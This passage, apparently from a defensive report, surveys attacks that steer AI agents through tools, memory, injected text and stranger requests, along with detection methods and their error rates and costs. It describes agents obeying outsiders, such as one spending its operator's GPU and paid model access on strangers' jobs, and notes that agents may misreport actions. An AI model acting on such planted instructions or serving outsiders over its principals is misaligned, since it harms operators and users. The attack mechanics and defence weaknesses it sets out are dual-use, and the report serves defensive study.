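*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the planted anomalies most like a hidden task. Some of its successful runs were altered to include loops and detours that wasted effort without changing the outcome. General-purpose models struggled to detect the data set's anomalies and struggled even more to locate the step where they began. A small model trained on such examples did better. Half of the runs in the data set contained an anomaly, a far higher share than an operator would see. The detours also benefited no third party, so a detector trained on them would presumably flag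 an agent that was merely inefficient.

### Checking the tool instead

Scanning a tool's code before installation doesn't detect hidden questions. Zhang and colleagues tried two scanners for MCP tools. MCP-scan raised one warning, about the arithmetic symbols in a calculator's description. MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the modified tool and the original. The code that fetches a question looks like the code any tool uses to fetch data. If the tool runs on its author's server, the operator can't scan it.

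Scanners have trouble detecting even tools that steal their host machine's processing power, although this theft takes more distinctive code. *MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on real tools with such code added. Cisco's MCP scanner missed 90% of the tools misusing the CPU and all of those misusing the GPU. Bandit, a general checker for Python code, missed only 5% and 30%, respectively. But it also flagged about 63% of 1,147 harmless code repositories, so its warnings would be little help in choosing a tool.

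Network traffic is a better signal if the tool runs on the operator's machine, because the tool then has to send the answer to its author over the network. *ShieldNet*, a detector by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), records and decrypts the traffic during each tool call and has a small language model classify it. They added 29 kinds of malicious network activity to tools from 139 real MCP servers, without changing what the tools returned. ShieldNet caught nearly all of the modified tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Models that read the agents' traces caught almost none, which is expected because the malicious activity doesn't appear in the traces.

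LeechHijack does leave text in the trace, so the two methods complement each other. ShieldNet's results are weak evidence of how well it would detect LeechHijack, because the added code ran on every call, whereas a hidden task may appear in one call out of many. A short exchange with the author's server may also look like the ordinary traffic of a tool that fetches data. Yuan and colleagues exclude tools that run on remote servers, where the operator sees only the agent's normal calls.

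An operator can also learn what a tool normally returns and look for departures from it. This works best for tools with regular results. A calculator should return a number, so the agent software could reject anything else, including a LeechHijack question, before it reaches the model. A search tool may return almost any text, so a question among its results looks ordinary.

*ProbeID* (2026) measured how much real tools' answers vary by sending each tool the same requests three times. File and database tools were among the consistent ones, while a weather service and several search tools gave different answers to identical requests. After allowing for each tool's usual variation, it found that four of 59 tools changed behaviour within 24 hours. Nothing suggests that these changes were malicious, so an alarm for any change would mostly report ordinary updates. Staying on one version of a tool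 wouldn't necessarily prevent such changes.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) proposes a defence called SHIELD for tools that behave well until people trust them. SHIELD learns a baseline from a tool's early results and compares later results with it, using a language model for some of the comparisons. This suits the attack Zhang and colleagues describe, in which the tool's author waits until the tool is popular and then switches on hidden tasks remotely. But if the tool inserts hidden tasks from the first day, they become part of the baseline.

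## How can an operator notice that an agent's actions serve someone else?

Steering an agent can leave its token count almost unchanged, so an operator has to look at what the agent did, what prompted it, and who gained. In two cases outside the laboratory, the evidence was in a tool's source code and in the links in people's email, neither of which a cost report covers.

### An email tool that copied every message

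Companies use Postmark to send email. In September 2025 a developer took the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an address the developer controlled in the BCC field of every email an agent sent through the server. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

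The agent chose the right action, but the tool then added an extra address to the email. A trace would show an ordinary request to send an email and an ordinary confirmation. The model never processed the extra address, so the copying used no tokens.

Koi, the company that later counted malicious skills on ClawHub, found the line after its software flagged a change between versions. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. Koi published its findings on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and a public database of malicious packages listed the tool the next day (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Operators who relied on public warnings waited at least eight days after the malicious version appeared.

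Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but judging by the dates, this one's 15 harmless versions spanned only two days. Koi, which sells protection against such tools, estimates that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on a guess that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total.

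An operator could have caught the copying by comparing the agent's requests with Postmark's log. If the agent asked the tool to send a message to one address and the log shows two, something added the second address. This check doesn't require a model and can raise an alarm after the first email. It would also flag a company's own archiving address, but the operator could add that to a list of exceptions. The check works only if the outside service keeps a record that the tool can't change.

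### Recommendations planted in memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to add to these memories. The button opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

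Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, including one security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed to website owners as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the memory, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported. The review would also have missed buttons on web pages that nobody linked to by email.

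*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well instructions in a document that the user shares with an assistant can plant memories, such as a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the planted memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to affect its actions as an agent. A saved memory does nothing until the assistant retrieves and uses it. The full attack, from saving the memory to using it, changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation tests where a separate program managed the memory.

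To find planted recommendations, Microsoft suggests searching email, chat messages and click records for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The search takes almost no effort and can find a link before anyone clicks it. Microsoft gives no error rates, but the search would flag a harmless prompt that asks for citations and might miss a planted prompt in another language.

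The button puts the instruction in the user's message, so a detector that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would treat the instruction as something the user wanted. In later conversations, the remembered instruction looks like one of the user's preferences. Recording the source of each memory, such as the link or document that was open at the time, would let the user tell the two apart.

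### Ordinary work for the wrong person

An outsider may not need to hide anything if the agent accepts requests from strangers. Zeng and colleagues built ResourceHijackBench to test this, with 300 scenarios and three prompts for each. The scenarios cover six kinds of resource: computing capacity, access permissions, usage budgets, identity and reputation, private knowledge, and communication channels. Each agent ran in an isolated environment that recorded its tool calls, because an agent may report actions it didn't take.

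The attacks succeeded in 70.0% of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89.6% with GPT-5.5, with two other models in between. When the outsider asked for the resource itself, such as the key to a paid service, the success rate was only 3.4% to 7.6%.

In 83.3% of the failed attacks on Gemini, the model never used the resource, and it gave a safety reason in only 4.8%. The other three models gave a safety reason in about half of the failed attacks on them. Gemini's lower rate therefore doesn't mean it was better at recognising misuse.

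Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks on agents they had deployed. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent used its operator's paid model access to run an evaluation for a stranger. In a group chat on the workplace app Lark, another agent used its operator's graphics processor to train a model for an outsider.

The team then compared four defences in OpenClaw, using the same attacks for each.

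| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Written safety policy in the agent's instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| AgentDoG, a safety model for agents | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

ResGate, the team's own defence, uses a language model to list the type of resource and operation a request involves. Ordinary code then looks up whether the requester may use that resource in that way. The requester's identity comes from the login system, so claiming in the message to be the project's maintainer doesn't gain them access.

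The decision was fairly easy in this test because the attackers were anonymous, and the rules allowed anonymous requesters only to check a resource's status. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the model probably failed to notice that the request involved a protected resource. The success rate remained highest for private knowledge, at 58.7%, and fell to 6.0% for identity and reputation. The attacks weren't adapted to ResGate, so a determined attacker might do better.

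ResGate checks only the initial request. If an authorised employee asks for a summary and a tool's result then contains an instruction to start a training job, ResGate won't stop the job because it has already approved the run. It protects an agent that takes requests from many people, but the agent needs another safeguard against instructions in tool results.

### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

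A malicious tool can get the agent to call it by claiming to help with another tool. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, gives the example of a tool that offers to add tax and tips to the fares returned by a taxi service. The agent then calls it after every fare lookup. Such a tool can collect data from the conversation or change the results the user sees.

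Researchers automatically generated malicious companion tools for 66 real tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index collections. For 50 of the real tools (about 75%), the agent called the companion in at least one of five trials. The companions collected data in 48 cases and altered information in 45. In one run, a companion changed the stock the agent was looking up from Netflix to Nike.

These counts show how many honest tools an attacker could exploit, but don't mean that anyone had exploited them. The 66 tools were the ones, out of 281, that the team could set up easily. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. It was more vulnerable than the two smaller models the team tried, probably because it was better at relating one tool's description to another's.

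Four existing defences made little difference. In tests on ten tools, the agent called a companion tool before the real one in 78% of trials without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. The defences mostly look for instructions that don't fit the task, but a companion tool's description does fit. One defence, AirGap, is meant to limit the data each tool receives, but companion tools collected data in 55% of trials with it and 49% without it.

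A tool's author can also write its description so that agents choose it over a competing tool. Li and colleagues tested this on ACE, a security system that first plans which kinds of tool a task needs and then looks for the closest matches. They added a malicious fare-lookup tool whose description matched ACE's plan more closely than the honest tool's did, and ACE always chose the malicious one. In a separate experiment, they rewrote companions' descriptions to suit the model's preferences. For five of six tools, this raised the share of trials in which the agent called the companion. For a Wikipedia tool, the share rose from 57% to 74%.

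A provider that charges per call could profit, without stealing anything, from a description that leads agents to choose its tool more often. An operator can test for this by rewriting the descriptions of competing tools in plain language and shuffling their order. If the agent then chooses a tool much less often, the tool's original wording was responsible. That wording may still be honest, since a clear description also helps a good tool.

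An outsider can steer an agent without supplying a tool at all. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server*, studied attacks in which a web page or message tells the agent to read private data with one honest tool and send it out with another. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 tools (8.7%) that could serve at least one step:

| Step | Usable tools |
|---|---|
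| Bring in text that an outsider could have written | 487 |
| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data out | 190 |

Some tools could serve more than one step. The usable tools were on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had tools for all three steps, so an outsider would usually depend on which servers the operator had combined.

The team built ten such combinations, and nine leaked data in at least one of ten trials. In a further test of one combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 45 attempts, while most attempts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack with a true success rate of about 6% could still produce 45 failures in a row, and the attackers didn't revise their text after it failed.

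### Tests against attackers who adapt

Early tests of defences often used a fixed set of attacks, so they revealed little about how well those defences would work against an attacker who sees an attempt fail and tries again. In *MetaPI* (November 2026), Wang, Xiang and colleagues let a language model revise each attack up to 12 times after seeing how the agent responded. They created 183 attacks by adding malicious text to existing tests of agents' skills.

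The table gives their results for AppWorld, in which a personal assistant works with simulated apps. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that one run in 1,000 contains an attack.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Score on tasks without an attack | Tokens used | Honest tasks lost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.00× | – |
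| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× | About 80 |
| Checking calls against the task (DRIFT) | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× | About 440 |
| Re-running without the request (MELON) | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67× | About 1,200 |
| Tracking data (CaMeL) | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× | About 980 |

MELON lowers the score on honest tasks by 17.4 points, equivalent to losing 174 tasks in 1,000 runs. It also reduces an attack's chance of success by 14.6 points. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, the operator loses about 1,200 honest tasks for each attack MELON prevents. An operator might accept this if the agent controls a bank account, but not if it writes summaries.

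Judging by the percentages, each method faced only 48 attacks, so MELON and DRIFT differ by just six attacks. Spotlighting labels outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Its small loss on honest tasks could be due to chance. It did better than the more expensive MELON in two of the study's three test environments, but it raises no alert, so the operator wouldn't learn which tool had delivered the attack.

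Attacks that changed an action the user wanted succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. In one example from the study, the user asks the agent to request $31 from a friend for dinner, and the attack changes the amount to $300. The trace shows the expected tool call with the expected person, and only the amount is wrong.

### Comparing each action with the request

A detector can check whether each action serves the user's request. This is most useful for catching actions unrelated to the task, such as sending an email when the user asked only for a summary. The detector can also block an action before the agent carries it out.

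AlignmentCheck looks for mismatches between an agent's actions and the request it received. In ResourceHijackBench, it cut the attack success rate from 84.1% to 55.1%, but the share of permitted tasks the agent completed also fell by 25 percentage points, a relative drop of more than a quarter. Attacks still succeeded partly because an outsider could make the request directly, so the agent's action matched it.

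DRIFT sets rules for each task, checks the agent's calls against them, and tries to isolate injected instructions. In VitaBench, a simulation of customer service, it reduced the attack success rate from 45.9% to 18.8%. The score on legitimate tasks fell from 96.0% to 83.7%, and token use rose by 41%. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, since an agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs an unplanned step.

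### Re-running a step without the request

If text returned by a tool makes the agent act even when the user hasn't asked for anything, the text probably contains instructions. *MELON* (2025) tests for this by running the model a second time at each step, with the same tool results but with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content. It saves any tool calls the model makes in this second run, and stops the agent if the real run makes a similar call at that step or later.

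MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, then compares the tool calls from both runs. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, and a search result contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts. In the second run, the agent has no reason to search for flights, but it may still try to forward the contacts. If it also tries this in the real run, the calls match and MELON flags an attack. MELON allows the flight search because it appears only in the real run.

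In the original test, on 629 combinations of tasks and attacks, the MELON defence cut the attacks' average success rate with GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24% and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. But the attacks came from four standard types and weren't adapted to MELON. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an automated search for better attacks reached 76% success against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, even without information about how MELON works.

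Wang and colleagues' results were less extreme. Across their three test environments, 25.9% to 35.4% of attacks succeeded against MELON, compared with 44.4% to 50.0% without a defence. *MINE* (2026) tested MELON on questions about documents that contained adaptive attacks. Few attacks succeeded, but this was because MELON discarded the documents, and the share of correct answers fell to 9.80% in one test and 0.86% in another. MELON was designed to check tool calls, so this test may underestimate its value for agents, but it shows that a system can have a low attack success rate because it no longer does its job.

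Re-running also causes false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in an email, the email alone may trigger the same calls. A skill could cause the same problem, since it consists of instructions. And the test doesn't help if the tool's code changes the action after the model calls it, as postmark-mcp's did, because the model's calls are normal.

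In Wang and colleagues' tests, MELON increased token use by 66% to 73%. If costs rose in proportion, the operator who spends $1,000 a day would pay roughly $700 more. Checking a random 5% of stored traces would cost about $35 a day. These checks couldn't prevent an action, but repeated alerts about the same tool would give the operator a reason to investigate it.

### Tracking which data influenced which call

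An operator can also record where each piece of data came from and what the agent used it for. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks the source of each value and checks it against a set of rules before each tool call. A rule might let text from a web page appear in the body of an email but not determine the recipient.

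No attack succeeded against CaMeL in AppWorld, although with 48 attacks the true rate could be as high as 6%. Wang and colleagues say that problems in delivering the attack text to CaMeL affected its results. CaMeL also lowered the score on honest tasks from 82.5% to 33.7% and more than doubled token use. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL didn't complete any honest tasks either. Many tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do next, which is difficult when it has to plan first.

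An operator who only wants to detect steering could record where the values in an agent's actions came from, without blocking anything. This is most useful for recipients, account numbers, amounts and web addresses, because changing one of them can redirect a whole action. If the recipient of a payment appears only in a search result, and not in the user's request or the company's list of suppliers, someone should review the payment. Looking up a value in stored text takes very little compute, but the check's error rate would need testing, since agents often find addresses through legitimate searches.

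Zhao and colleagues recommend monitoring sequences of calls for the same reason. An agent that reads an outside page, opens a private file and then sends a message has completed the three steps of their attack, but it may have been doing what the user asked, such as comparing a competitor's prices with internal ones and emailing the result to a colleague. The recipient's address and where the agent got it help distinguish an attack from a legitimate task. The team doesn't report how often this monitoring would raise a false alarm.

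Tracking shows where information came from, not whether it is true. If a tool that is supposed to supply stock prices reports a price 10% too high, the agent uses the right source and still reaches the wrong answer.

### Watching descriptions and connections

The agent software receives each tool's description before the model does, so it can save a copy and report any change. An exact comparison catches every change and uses no tokens, but it also reports ordinary updates. An operator with 50 tools that each change once a month would have about 600 changes to review a year. A model could sort them, but it might miss a dangerous one.

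Li and colleagues point out that a tool can fetch its description from its author's server while running, so the software has to repeat this comparison whenever it loads a tool. Their malicious tools could also have vague descriptions and general names for the data they requested, while the code that misused the data stayed on the server.

Comparing versions of the code worked for postmark-mcp because the package was public. Koi doesn't say how often its software flags harmless updates.

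Watching outbound connections can reveal a tool that contacts an unexpected address. It might not have revealed postmark-mcp, which added an extra recipient to a message it was supposed to send through Postmark, so a filter based on allowed addresses would have let the connection through. The traffic detector ShieldNet also inspects the content and might have detected the extra recipient.

An attacker who knows about this monitoring can leave the tool's description unchanged and send the data through a service the tool normally uses. The attacker can also run the tool on a remote server, where the operator can't observe it.

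### When the action looks reasonable

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose an invoicing service, and a comparison tool ranks one product first because its maker pays the tool's author a commission. The agent recommends that product. The checks described so far would probably find nothing wrong, because the user asked for a recommendation, the operator chose the tool, and the product may be good.

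Wang and colleagues propose judging whether outside text goes too far by who controls it and what that person has the right to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications, but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved the hire. A supplier may set the amount on its own bill, but the sender of an unrelated email may not change it.

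The rule is clear for planted memories, because a company may say its product is good, but only the user can say what the user prefers. It is less helpful with the comparison tool, whose author has the right to rank products. The problem is the undisclosed payment, which doesn't appear in the ranking. The rule's error rate as a detector is also unknown, because Wang and colleagues designed it to select realistic attacks for their tests.

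An operator can still measure whether the tool changes the agent's choices. The operator runs the same kinds of request with the tool and with a neutral substitute, and counts how often the agent recommends each product. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares without and with the tool, the number of runs needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for token counts. To detect a tool that raises a product's share from 20% to 35%, the operator needs about 135 runs in each group, which would cost about $6 in total at 2.2 cents a run. Detecting an increase from 20% to 80% requires about seven runs in each group. The operator can test a suspicious memory the same way, by running the requests with and without it.

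A difference doesn't prove that anyone paid for the recommendation. An honest tool with better information should also change the agent's choices, so the operator needs evidence of a financial interest. Links may contain a referral code, as they did in the money-radar skill, and software can search for these codes. The tool's author may also own the product or list its maker as a partner. If the payment is private and the link contains no code, the operator may be able to show that the tool favours a product but not why.
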